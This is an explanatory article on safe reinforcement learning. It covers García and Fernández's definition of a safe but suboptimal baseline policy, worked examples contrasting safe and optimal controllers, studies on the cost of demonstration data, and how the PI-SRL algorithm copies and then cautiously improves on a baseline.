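# Learning from a safe but suboptimal baseline policy

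## What a baseline policy is and what it is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. A baseline policy is a way of acting that exists before this learning starts. It is usually safe but far from the best possible, and the agent can start from it and fall back on it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) formally defines such a policy and makes three claims about it. The paper deals with tasks in which mistakes do damage, such as learning to hover a helicopter.

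A hovering helicopter tips over and falls without constant correction. Ng, Kim and colleagues describe its dynamics as complex, asymmetric, noisy and non-linear in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*. García and Fernández used a simulated version from a 2009 competition between learning programs, which illustrates the basic terms. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here with twelve numbers for position, velocity, rate of rotation and orientation. An *action* is what the agent does next, here four numbers for the controls. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that here is higher the closer the helicopter stays to its target point. An *episode* is one attempt, which lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first. It crashes if it drifts more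 than 20 metres away, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilts more than 30 degrees from the target orientation, or spins faster than two full turns per second.

The *return* is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return possible in the task.

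An agent that starts with no knowledge can find a good policy only through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose effects it doesn't know. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. With ε = 0.1, a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps contains about 600 random movements of the controls. If only one in a thousand of these starts a fall from which the helicopter cannot recover, the chance of completing the flight is 0.999 to the power of 600, or about 55 per cent, even if the other 5,400 actions are perfect.

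A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, but a crash on a real machine can end the experiment. García and Fernández add that a real robot often cannot gather as much experience as random exploration needs, because much of that experience comes from regions the best policy never visits. Their main objection to random exploration is that an agent without prior knowledge has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

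### Error states and risk

The terms for "bad state" come from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), work that dates from 2005. An *error state* is a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. García and Fernández use a slightly narrower definition, in which an error state ends the episode with damage to the agent, the learning system or something else. Other final states end the episode without harm, such as when a car is parked in its garage.

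The *risk* of a state s under a policy π, written ρ^π(s), is the probability that an agent which starts in s and follows π ends in an error state. It is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. In any other state, it depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, suppose a robot is one step from its goal, on a path beside a cliff. On each attempt, a hasty policy has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the goal and a 10 per cent chance of falling; otherwise the robot stays put and tries again. Its risk satisfies ρ = 0.1 + 0.3ρ, which gives about 0.14. A cautious policy has a 29 per cent chance of reaching the goal and a 1 per cent chance of falling, so ρ = 0.01 + 0.7ρ, which gives about 0.03. The cautious policy has less than a quarter of the hasty policy's risk, but the robot takes an average of 3.3 attempts to reach the goal or fall, compared with 1.4 under the hasty policy.

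Defining risk is not enough to prevent accidents, because the risk still has to be estimated. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learns it from experience, alongside the expected return, and that experience has to include some accidents. When García and Fernández adapted the algorithm to the helicopter, with its more cautious settings it learned the risk only at around episode 3,000, and the helicopter crashed much less often after that. In a business simulator where the error state was bankruptcy, the agent went bankrupt too seldom to learn the risk at all. An agent therefore needs some information about danger from outside its own experience to be safe in the early episodes.

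### The definition and its three assumptions

A baseline policy is one source of such information. García and Fernández also call it the "baseline behavior" or the "teacher", and their Definition 7 makes three assumptions about it:

1. It can give safe demonstrations of the task, that is, recorded sequences of states and the actions taken in them, from which the learner can extract prior knowledge.
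2. It can support the exploration that follows. In unknown states (those far from any state for which the learner has a stored action) it advises suboptimal actions that reduce the probability of entering an error state and bring the system back to a known situation.
3. Its performance is far from optimal.

Under the second assumption, the probability of an accident is reduced, but accidents can still happen. The definition also doesn't require the baseline policy to be expert or to come from a human. García and Fernández used automatic controllers in their experiments, although most earlier studies had relied on human teachers.

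The third assumption is that the baseline is suboptimal, because otherwise, they write, "learning would be pointless" and one could simply run the existing policy. This assumption describes when the method is worth using, and the method does not need it to work. When they started the helicopter learner from a near-optimal policy, its performance did not get worse and seemed to improve slightly. Their ordinary helicopter baseline left a lot of room for improvement, earning about −78,000 per episode against about −14,000 for the near-optimal policy, though neither crashed.

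The first two assumptions correspond to two different uses of the baseline. Before learning, the baseline serves as a demonstrator. The learner copies its recorded actions by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state, and so starts with passable behaviour instead of random behaviour. During learning, the baseline supplies *backup actions* when the learner reaches a state for which it has no stored action. García and Fernández's PI-SRL algorithm uses the same baseline for both.

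The jobs make different demands. For the first, a pilot can fly for an afternoon, and a recording of the flight is enough from then on. For the second, the baseline has to be available throughout learning and cope with situations that the learner's experiments produce, which its own flying might never have led to. The first job can't replace the second, because a good start makes visits to dangerous states rarer during later exploration but doesn't prevent them on its own. García and Fernández stress this in their survey, explaining that exploration can lead to new states in which the learner has no information on how to act.

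### Safe, good and optimal

Avoiding error states, doing the task well, and having the highest possible expected return are three different properties of a policy that are easily confused. A car-parking task from the 2012 work illustrates the difference. The car starts in a walled area and has to get around an obstacle to reach a garage. The reward for parking is up to 10, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step and 1 for hitting a wall or the obstacle.

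Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that there are only two routes to the garage. A detour takes 60 steps and never ends in a collision, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. A shortcut takes 30 steps and returns 10 − 3 = 7 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the car hits the obstacle after 15 steps, for a return of −1.5 − 1 = −2.5. The shortcut's expected return is 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 6.05, so it is the optimal policy even though it has a one in ten chance of a collision. The detour becomes optimal only if the collision penalty exceeds 21.5.

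| Safe | Good at the task | Optimal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | the detour, when a collision costs 50 |
| yes | yes | no | the detour, when a collision costs 1 |
| yes | no | no | driving in circles in open space, never parking |
| no | yes | yes | the shortcut, when a collision costs 1 |
| no | yes | no | the shortcut, when a collision costs 50 |
| no | no | no | steering at random until the car hits a wall |

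A policy can also be optimal and still perform poorly if the task is hard enough. In a gale, for example, even the best possible hovering may be poor.

The conflict between return and safety also appeared in the experiments. García and Fernández found that Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm performed better when set to favour reward over risk than at its other settings, but it kept driving the car into the wall. They avoid the conflict by counting a parking policy as optimal only if it is both fast and free of failures. So when they call a baseline suboptimal, they mean that a better policy exists that is also safe. Their parking baseline never hit anything, but it took the long way round the obstacle when there was a shorter way past the other side.

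Safety alone is not enough to make a policy a baseline either. The circling car will never have an accident, but it cannot demonstrate parking, so it fails the first assumption of Definition 7.

### Two other things called a baseline

A baseline policy gives the learner actions to copy and something to fall back on. In most of machine learning, "baseline" instead means a benchmark, an existing system whose score a new one should beat. García and Fernández also use benchmarks, comparing PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm and with the evolutionary method that won the helicopter event in 2009. The learner never takes an action from these benchmarks, so removing the comparison would not change its behavior.

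The word "baseline" has another meaning in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. There, a baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from each return before the adjustment. It does not choose actions and has no bearing on safety. If two actions earn 101 and 99, subtracting 100 leaves +1 and −1, making it clear which action should become more likely. The subtraction makes estimates of the direction of adjustment less noisy, and it leaves their average unchanged as long as the number does not depend on the action, because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

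### Where the idea came from

García and Fernández's survey traces the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. In the early 1990s, Lin had a learner replay lessons from a teacher between its own episodes, and Clouse and Utgoff built an interface that let a human watch a learner and step in with an action. In 1997, Clouse had the learner itself ask for help when its estimates of the best and worst actions were nearly equal. This test of uncertainty is unreliable in a maze, where one wrong step is easy to undo and the true values of all actions are close together. In 2000, Smart and Kaelbling used example runs to give a learner its first estimates of which actions were worth taking, so it spent less time on random ones.

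Much of the urgency behind this line of work came from helicopters. Ng and colleagues had avoided trial and error in the air by fitting a model of the helicopter's dynamics and learning to hover in that model. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, started from a human's control of the machine. According to *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about their paper, the algorithm builds a model from the human's data, finds the best policy for that model and tries it out. If the policy works badly, the algorithm adds the new experience to the data and repeats the cycle. Abbeel and Ng proved that, under certain assumptions about the task, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the human. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous helicopter aerobatics through apprenticeship learning*, later taught helicopters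 difficult manoeuvres from expert demonstrations. One of these was "chaos", which a helicopter performed after the expert had demonstrated only in-place flips.

The competition task had no human expert to learn from, but its software included a ready-made controller. Martín H. and de Lope, who won the helicopter event in 2009, added neural networks that copied several error-free teachers to the starting population of an evolutionary algorithm, and allowed only slight changes between generations. Koppejan and Whiteson also evolved networks from the supplied controller. García and Fernández found that the earlier work with teachers lacked an explicit definition of risk. PI-SRL includes one and uses it to determine when the baseline should take over.

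### The three claims

In the paragraph that follows Definition 7, García and Fernández make three claims about baseline policies, with little argument for any of them:

1. A policy that is not optimal is often easier to implement or generate than an optimal one.
2. A baseline policy cannot demonstrate the correct action for every possible state.
3. The action it supplies should, at the very least, be safer than one obtained through random exploration.

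The first is a claim about cost, and "often" allows for exceptions. The second is a limitation that matters most for backup actions, because the learner needs them in exactly the states missing from the demonstrations. The third is worded with "should", so it is a condition that whoever chooses the baseline has to check. A controller that is safe along its usual route may not meet that condition elsewhere.

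## Why a safe suboptimal policy can be easier to obtain than an optimal one

García and Fernández describe non-optimal policies as "often easy (or easier) to implement or generate" than optimal ones. "Easier" means that an acceptable policy takes less work to find than the best one, whereas "easy" means that it takes little work. For example, a safe way to fly a new kind of aircraft could take ten years to find and still be easier to find than the best way.

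García and Fernández assume elsewhere in the paper that, in their tasks, an optimal action never leads to an error state. Under that assumption, an optimal policy is also safe, so finding a safe policy can't take more work than finding an optimal one. Whether it takes much less work depends on four premises: that safe policies are more numerous than optimal ones, that safety takes less knowledge, that people can check a simple policy, and that competent demonstrators are more common than perfect ones. García and Fernández argue for none of these, and each is open to an objection.

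### Many safe policies, one best policy

A small control problem makes it possible to count the safe policies. Let x be how far a machine has drifted from where it should be. At each step the drift changes according to

x′ = 1.2x + u + w,

where x′ is the next value of x, u is the controller's action, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, which lies between −1 and 1 and which the controller can't predict. Without any action, the drift grows by 20 per cent per step even in still air. The machine starts at x = 0, and it enters an error state if x goes above 1.5 or below −1.5. Consider only policies of the form u = −Kx, which push back in proportion to the drift. The number K is the gain.

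Putting u = −Kx into the equation gives x′ = ax + w, where a = 1.2 − K is the part of the drift that remains after the correction. In the worst case, every disturbance has full strength and adds to the existing drift. The drift then has size 1 after one step, 1 + |a| after two and 1 + |a| + |a|² after three. If |a| is below 1, this sum approaches 1/(1 − |a|) and never exceeds it. The policy is therefore safe against every sequence of disturbances if 1/(1 − |a|) is at most 1.5, which requires |a| to be at most 1/3. Any K from 0.867 to 1.533 meets this condition.

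To define an optimal policy, the problem also needs a cost. Suppose that each step costs x² + u², so that both drifting and correcting are expensive, and that the best policy has the lowest average cost in the long run. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the long-run variance V of the drift satisfies V = a²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − a²). The average cost is V + K²V, or

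σ²(1 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²).

The gain with the lowest cost comes from the standard Riccati equation, which *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives for linear systems of any size. For this problem it reduces to P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0, where P is the lowest possible average cost in units of σ². The positive solution is P = 1.952, so the best gain is K = 1.2P/(P + 1) = 0.794.

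| Gain K | Limit of the drift in the worst case | Average cost (in units of σ²) | Worst-case limit if 1.2 is really 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.794, the lowest cost of all | 1.68 | 1.952 | 1.84 |
| 0.867, the lowest cost among safe gains | 1.50 | 1.970 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.083 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.440 | 1.05 |
| 1.533, the highest safe gain | 1.50 | 3.770 | 1.40 |

The gain that minimizes the cost function is unsafe, because three full-strength gusts in the same direction take the drift to 1, then 1.41, then 1.57, and damage occurs at 1.5. The cost function doesn't include this damage, so the policy that minimizes it corrects less and accepts more drift.

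García and Fernández would not call that policy optimal, because they count only safe policies. The best safe gain is then K = 0.867, exactly at the lower edge of the safe range, because the cost rises steadily as K increases from 0.794. If the designer has measured the coefficient as 1.2 and it is really 1.25, the same three gusts push the drift to 1.53 with this gain, and the machine enters an error state. With K = 1, the drift stays below 1.34 even then, and the cost is only 5.8 per cent higher than at K = 0.867. No policy can have a cost below 1.952, so a safe rule more elaborate than u = −Kx could reduce the cost by at most 0.9 per cent compared with K = 0.867.

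The safe gains span an interval 0.667 wide, a third of the range that keeps the drift from growing without limit (0.2 to 2.2). A designer who picks a gain near the middle of the safe interval can be wrong about many things and still be safe. Only one gain is best, and the gains whose cost is within 1 per cent of the minimum lie between 0.867 and 0.901, a twentieth of the safe interval.

Comparing an interval with a single point exaggerates the difference, because hardly anyone needs the exact optimum. Gains whose cost is within 5 per cent of the best safe cost reach up to 0.987 and make up almost a fifth of the safe range, so a good policy is about five times rarer than a safe one. The difference grows when a policy has more numbers to set. With ten independent copies of this problem, safe gains drawn at random would come within 5 per cent of the best in all ten about once in 26 million attempts.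 Safe policies become rare too. Gains drawn at random from all those that prevent unlimited growth would be safe in all ten about once in 59,000 attempts, so random search is also a poor way to find a safe policy in large problems.

A more serious objection is that the number of safe policies depends on how much drift the task allows. If the machine fails at a drift of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the safe range shrinks to gains between 1.11 and 1.29. If it fails beyond 1, only K = 1.2 is safe, because the controller has to cancel the old drift completely before the next gust. That policy is then also the best safe one, so finding a safe policy is no easier than finding the best safe policy. If the limit is below 1, no policy is safe, because a single gust is enough to cause a failure.

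### Rough knowledge and exact knowledge

An optimal policy requires knowledge of the rewards and of the dynamics, the way the state responds to actions. In the example, a designer who knows what is dangerous can choose a safe gain without knowing the rewards, though the example does not show that the designer can also do without the dynamics. The safe range does not depend on the cost, so the designer does not need to know what fuel will cost next year. If the weight on corrections falls to a tenth of its value, so that each step costs x² + 0.1u², the lowest-cost gain moves from 0.79 to 1.10, but the safe gains remain those between 0.867 and 1.533.

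Safety also depends on the dynamics, so the other half is wrong as it stands. With K = 1, the machine is safe if the true coefficient is between 0.67 and 1.33, but if it is 1.4, the drift can approach 1.67. Safety also requires knowing which way the controller's actions push the drift. If the motor is wired backwards, so that the drift changes by −u instead of u, every gain in the safe range more than doubles the drift at each step.

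Choosing a safe policy requires less precise knowledge of the system than choosing the best safe policy. A designer can pick K = 1 after measuring the coefficient to within 10 per cent, but the best safe gain of 0.867 allows no error in one direction. In problems like this one, where the cost has a single minimum and that minimum is unsafe, lowering the cost uses up the safety margin. The best safe policy therefore lies on the safety limit, where a small mistake about the dynamics has the worst consequences. When the cost function penalizes corrections only lightly and the lowest-cost gain is 1.10, the optimal policy also has a safety margin, so a designer has less reason to settle for another one.

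A baseline can also contain knowledge of danger that nobody has written down. A helicopter pilot knows how far the aircraft can safely tilt, even without knowing any control theory. The claim that a safe suboptimal policy is easier to obtain than an optimal one is therefore stronger for human demonstrators than for controllers that an engineer has to design from scratch.

### A simple policy can be checked

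The proof that K = 1 is safe takes a few lines of algebra. Most neural networks with thousands of weights have no comparable proof, even when they perform better. Engineers have long used this difference between simple and complex controllers, and it is central to Lui Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha questioned the common belief that building the same software in several different ways makes a system robust, and proposed using a simple component to protect the system from a complex one.

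The resulting design is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a system that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance controller, keeping the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, shows three parts: a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, a simple fallback that is highly reliable but performs worse, and a safety check with a switch between them.

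Sorting a list shows why the fallback can be mediocre. Suppose a company has a very fast sorting program that nobody fully understands. A short checking program can test whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the test, the system runs a slow textbook method that is proven correct. The company always gets a sorted list, however bad the fast program is, and the fallback's slowness only makes it wait longer when the fast program's output fails the test.

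The slides also give the usual formula for reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a time t. With a constant failure rate λ, this probability is e^(−λt). Suppose, with invented figures, that careful checking reduces a simple controller's failure rate to one in 10,000 hours, while the same effort reduces the rate of a controller ten times as complex to one in 1,000 hours. Over 1,000 hours of use, the simple controller has a 90 per cent chance of running without failure, and the complex one has a 37 per cent chance.

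The same arrangement works for the drifting machine. A complex controller can propose any action u, but the system accepts it only if 1.2x + u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The next gust can add at most 1, so the drift stays within 1.5. If the proposal fails the test, the system uses K = 1 instead, which always passes because it leaves a drift of at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 before the gust. This makes the unsafe gain of 0.794 usable. Its proposals pass the test while the drift is at most 1.23, and the fallback takes over beyond that. The safety proof depends only on the test and the fallback, so the complex controller could be anything, including a program that is still learning. García and Fernández's PI-SRL has the same form, except that its baseline takes over whenever the learner is in an unknown state.

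However, a check is only as reliable as the model it uses. If the coefficient is really 1.25, an action that passes the test can leave a drift of 0.575 instead of 0.5, and a gust can then increase it to 1.575. The designer has to tighten the test to 0.425 to cover that error. The switch also has to happen while the fallback can still recover. If a helicopter is already falling sideways, handing control to a reliable but slow controller may not help.

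A given task may also not have a simple policy. For example, nobody has a one-line rule for walking through a crowd without hurting anyone. García and Fernández similarly acknowledge that their method doesn't suit baselines so complex that the learner would need a prohibitive number of stored cases to copy them. Sha shows how to use a simple and reliable controller once an engineer has one, but does not measure how often engineers can build one.

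### Competent demonstrators are more common than perfect ones

A person may be able to perform a task even when no engineer can write down a rule for it. Many more people can drive a car than can drive it as fast as is safely possible, and for some tasks nobody knows what perfect performance would look like. Much of the training data in robotics comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the states and actions. *BridgeData V2*, a collection of more than 60,000 recordings, contains some suboptimal ones, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) predicts a growing reliance on novices who know nothing about policy learning or the mechanics of robots.

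Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured how a demonstrator's inexperience affects the value of their recordings. They used robomimic, a set of tasks and data released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task with a simulated robot arm, and the robomimic researchers labelled two of the people "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Guo and colleagues trained policies by behavioural cloning on recordings from the better pair, the worse pair, or both. They varied the number of recordings and calculated how many each pair had to supply to reach the same success rate.

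In a task called Square, where the arm places a square nut on a rod, the worse operators, who were inexperienced, had to supply 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the better ones. Most of this difference came from the 25-second time limit. The worse operators took 1.93 times as long on average, and the policies trained on their demonstrations were slow too. With 100 demonstrations, these policies succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts within 25 seconds and 52 per cent within 100 seconds. The success rate of policies trained on the better demonstrations rose only from 55 to 57 per cent. With the 100-second limit, the worse operators had to supply 1.11 times as many demonstrations as the better ones.

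This helps someone who needs a baseline, since a baseline can be slow, but it does not hold for every task. When the arm moved a can from one bin to another, the worse operators had to supply 1.88 times as many demonstrations as the better ones with the short limit and 1.61 times as many with the long one, so extra time removed less than a third of the gap.

Hiring the inexperienced operators didn't necessarily save money either. On Square, they needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations, and each demonstration took 1.93 times as long, so the recording time roughly tripled. Guo and colleagues calculate that hiring them saves money only if they earn less than a third of the better operators' hourly pay, or less than 47 per cent if the policy is allowed to take 100 seconds. An adequate demonstrator may be easier to find than a very good one, but a usable set of demonstrations from that person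 can cost more.

Combining recordings from operators of different skill made them less useful for training. On Square, a set drawn equally from two groups had to be 13 per cent larger than predicted from the value of each group's recordings alone, whatever the time limit. With 100 recordings and a limit of 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for policies trained only on the worse operators. In training sets of 40 recordings, even the two better operators' recordings were less useful combined than separate. One consistent, moderately skilled operator may therefore provide a better baseline than a group that includes experts.

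Policies trained on successful demonstrations can still learn their faults, though they copy some faults more closely than others. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of recording, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team trained policies on demonstrations that reached the goal by detours. The policies reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance but only 45 per cent of the extra jerkiness. The team also followed six operators who practised continuously for five to seven weeks. Their output rose from 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. People can evidently become competent demonstrators within weeks, at least for simple handling tasks.

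Several other measurements show what such data costs in time and money:

- About 48 seconds per demonstration for a single arm in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), or two hours for 150.
- An average of 228 seconds per successful recording in *Duet* (2026), where the tasks involve two robots.
- Two people and about 14 minutes of recorded demonstration per person-hour in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026).
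- A quoted price of $117 for an hour of data in China, and $290 for labour alone in North America, in *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026).

These sums are modest for a laboratory, but they vary with the equipment as well as the person. In *ImMimic* (2025), the speed and success rate of recording differed between robots and tasks, and the combinations that were easier to record also tended to produce better policies. This complicates the argument that demonstrators make a safe policy easier to obtain, because it suggests that demonstrations are easiest to collect where the task is already easy to learn.

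A language-model agent can take the place of a human demonstrator. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, such an agent rebuilds a task in simulation after a single calibration recording of the real robot. The agent writes a controller for the task and a program that judges success, then uses both to produce recordings. This costs an average of $21 in computing fees per task, another $5 to match the simulated images to the real scene, and $0.80 for each further recording. On five real tasks, policies trained on the agent's recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human recordings. If this holds on other tasks, the price of a competent demonstrator may soon depend more on how well a simulator represents the task than on human skill.

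All these studies measure success at handling objects, and none counts accidents. A policy that drops a nut has failed, but it has not damaged anything. The results therefore support the claim that adequate performance is widely available, but they do not show whether adequate policies are safe. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, warn that a baseline taken from demonstrations or a teacher may break the safety constraints of the new task. Good demonstrators also do not guarantee a good policy. After 100 demonstrations from the better operators, the copied policy on Square still failed in 43 per cent of attempts with the long time limit.

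A baseline also has to supply backup actions during learning, which a recording can't do. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience corrected a robot while it learned to hang up mugs. Over three rounds of 25 attempts each, the cumulative share of the work that the human took over fell for all three, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for the person who had intervened most. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three people and one task, but it suggests that the person standing by doesn't have to be an expert.

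### When any safe policy is hard to find

Many tasks have a resting action that is always available and always safe. A car in a car park can stop, and a robot arm can usually hold still. Finding a safe policy for these tasks is trivial, although a policy that only rests can't demonstrate the task. Unstable systems, such as a hovering helicopter, have no such action. If the drifting machine's controller does nothing, two gusts push the drift to 1 and then to 2.2, well past the limit.

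Safety then requires constant and sufficiently strong action. Suppose the controller's motor can't push harder than 1.1. One full-strength gust takes the drift to 1. At the next step, the instability adds 0.2 and another gust adds 1, so the controller would need a force of 1.2 to stop the drift from growing. The motor can't supply that, so the drift grows, and a larger drift takes even more force to stop. A long enough run of such gusts will push the drift past any limit, whatever the policy.

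The problem is worse when the dynamics are unknown. Tsiamis and colleagues studied how much data a program must collect to find a gain that only stabilises a linear system, so that the state does not grow without limit. Stability is a weaker requirement than safety in García and Fernández's sense, because a stable system can still pass through an error state. The program may also run any experiments that keep its average control energy bounded, without penalty for accidents. Even so, the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

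In one example, the states form a chain, and the controller can push only the last one directly. Each state affects the one before it, but only a fraction μ of the push gets through each link. The first state never returns to zero by itself. If two such systems differ only in the sign of the link from the second state to the first, no gain stabilises both, because a gain that stabilises one has the wrong sign for the other. The program has to learn the sign, but with ten states and μ = 0.5, only 1/512 of its push reaches the second state, and the disturbances affecting the first state hide the effect.

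Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a minimum number of samples N. To fail with probability at most δ on every system in the class, the program needs

N·σᵤ² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ)).

Here σᵤ² is the limit on the average squared action, and κ, the controllability index, is the number of steps the controller's actions take to influence every part of the state. With μ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and σᵤ² = 1, the minimum is about 243 samples for κ = 5, about 249,000 for κ = 10 and about 260 billion for κ = 20.

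Tsiamis and colleagues relied on disturbances that enter only at the first state, which makes the sign hard to detect. They left open whether stabilisation can be hard when disturbances affect every part of the system. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that it can. They also used two systems that no single gain can stabilise, but theirs differ slightly in how strongly the action affects the first state. In a version with ten states, where the first state triples at every step without correction and each link passes on half, the two systems differ by 0.002 in a single number. The program then needs about a million samples if actions and disturbances have the same variance.

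Zeng and colleagues ran a simulation in which only that number was unknown, so the system was, in their words, "trivially easy to identify". The amount of data the program needed to find a stabilising gain in 90 per cent of runs still rose exponentially with the number of states, because an estimate that would be excellent for most purposes was not accurate enough to keep the system stable.

These results describe the worst systems in a class, and most machines are easier to stabilise. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that the data requirement is at most exponential in κ, so it stays manageable when actions can reach every state within a few steps. The simulated helicopter has 12 state variables and 4 controls, so κ could be as low as 3 in a linear approximation. The results also concern learning from data alone, so an engineer with an accurate model can still calculate a stabilising gain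 for either chain without collecting any samples.

They do show that a safe policy can be hard to learn, even if an optimal one is harder. The gain with the lowest long-run cost in these problems also stabilises the system, so learning the optimal gain is at least as hard as learning a stabilising one. Tsiamis and colleagues also found that the cost of learning to act optimally grows exponentially with size in chains of integrators, where each state adds up the values of the next without decay. They could not show that stabilisation is hard in these systems. Learning a safe policy could therefore be much easier there than learning an optimal one, but nobody has proved that it is.

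Researchers often assume that a safe baseline is available instead of addressing how to obtain one. Both papers point out that many algorithms for learning control start from a stabilising controller that someone else has to provide. García and Fernández make a similar assumption, and they acknowledge in their conclusions that their method requires a baseline, which is not guaranteed to be present in all domains.

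### How far "often" is justified

No study has counted the tasks in which a safe baseline is easy to obtain. García and Fernández's experiments can't show how common such tasks are, because they could only include tasks that had a baseline. Their helicopter baseline came with the competition software, so someone else had already done the work and they obtained it with almost no effort.

Where optimal policies are safe, a safe policy is never harder to find than an optimal one. In tasks with some room for error it can be much easier, because a designer can stay away from the limits and ignore the rewards. A safe baseline is often easy to obtain, rather than just easier than an optimal policy, only in a narrower group of tasks. These are tasks that people or existing controllers already perform without serious accidents, and tasks with a resting action and a simple way to make progress from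 it. The group includes driving, most handling of objects and much of industrial control. For an unstable system with unknown dynamics and weak or indirect controls, finding any safe policy may take most of the effort.

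## How the PI-SRL algorithm learns from a baseline and improves on it

García and Fernández's PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) uses the baseline as both a demonstrator and a source of backup actions while cautiously searching for a better policy. The learner tries small variations on the actions it copied from the baseline and keeps those that work better.

### A memory of cases

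The learner's policy is a memory of cases. Each case contains a state, the action to take there, and a value, which estimates the return from that state onwards. To act in a new state, the learner finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance and takes the action stored with it.

A state is known if its nearest case lies within a distance θ, and unknown otherwise. PI-SRL gives known states a risk of 0 and unknown states a risk of 1. Unlike Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, this number measures only how unfamiliar a state is, so it can be 1 for a harmless state and 0 for a state right next to a wall. But the learner can calculate it from the first episode, without having had an accident.

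If θ is too large, the learner treats some states as known even though its stored actions don't suit them. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states while the baseline performs the task. If three moves cover distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, θ is 0.3. Each case then applies to states within about one average baseline step of it.

The memory also has a maximum size, η. If the baseline always follows the same path of n steps, n cases are enough. In a noisy task its paths spread out, so García and Fernández run the baseline several times and measure how far the other runs are from the first at each step. For each step, they add to n one case for every full θ of that distance. For example, a path of 100 steps with a spread of 3.5θ at every step needs 100 + 3 × 100 = 400 cases. When the memory grows beyond η, the algorithm deletes the cases that the learner has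 used least often.

### Step one: copying the baseline

The memory starts empty, so every state is unknown and the baseline chooses every action. The learner stores each state with the action the baseline chose. As the memory fills, more states become known. The learner takes the stored action in known states, and the baseline acts only in unknown ones.

In the helicopter task, recording the baseline's flights was not enough, because small copying errors took the helicopter into states that were not in the recording. In PI-SRL, the baseline takes over in those states, and its response is stored as a new case. In the parking and pole-balancing tasks, the learner took almost every action from memory after 40 to 50 episodes, and it had no accidents before reaching that point. In the business simulator, it reached that point after about 25 episodes.

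### Step two: improving the copy

Before it starts to explore, the learner runs the copied policy for a number of episodes and averages the returns that follow each stored state. These averages are the first values in the memory. Each episode of exploration then goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the learner draws an action from a normal distribution centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. About two-thirds of the draws differ from the stored action by less than σ.
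2. In an unknown state, the baseline supplies the action, and it keeps control until the agent is back in a known state.
3. At the end of the episode, the learner calculates the return that followed each unknown state and uses it as that state's value.
4. If the episode's total reward is more than 5 per cent below that of the best episode so far, the learner discards the whole episode.
5. Otherwise, the learner adds the unknown states to its memory and checks whether each new action in a known state was an improvement.

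The check in the last step uses the quantity

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the action, V(s) is the value of the state in which the learner took it, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the stored value predicted. The learner then replaces the stored action with the new one and raises V(s) by αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If δ is zero or negative, nothing changes.

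Suppose a car is in a state with value 4.0 and steers a little more sharply than the stored action. It receives the usual penalty of 0.1 for the step and reaches a state with value 4.3. Without discounting, δ = −0.1 + 4.3 − 4.0 = 0.2, so the learner replaces the stored action with the sharper turn. If the next state had a value of 4.05, δ would be −0.05 and the learner would keep the stored action.

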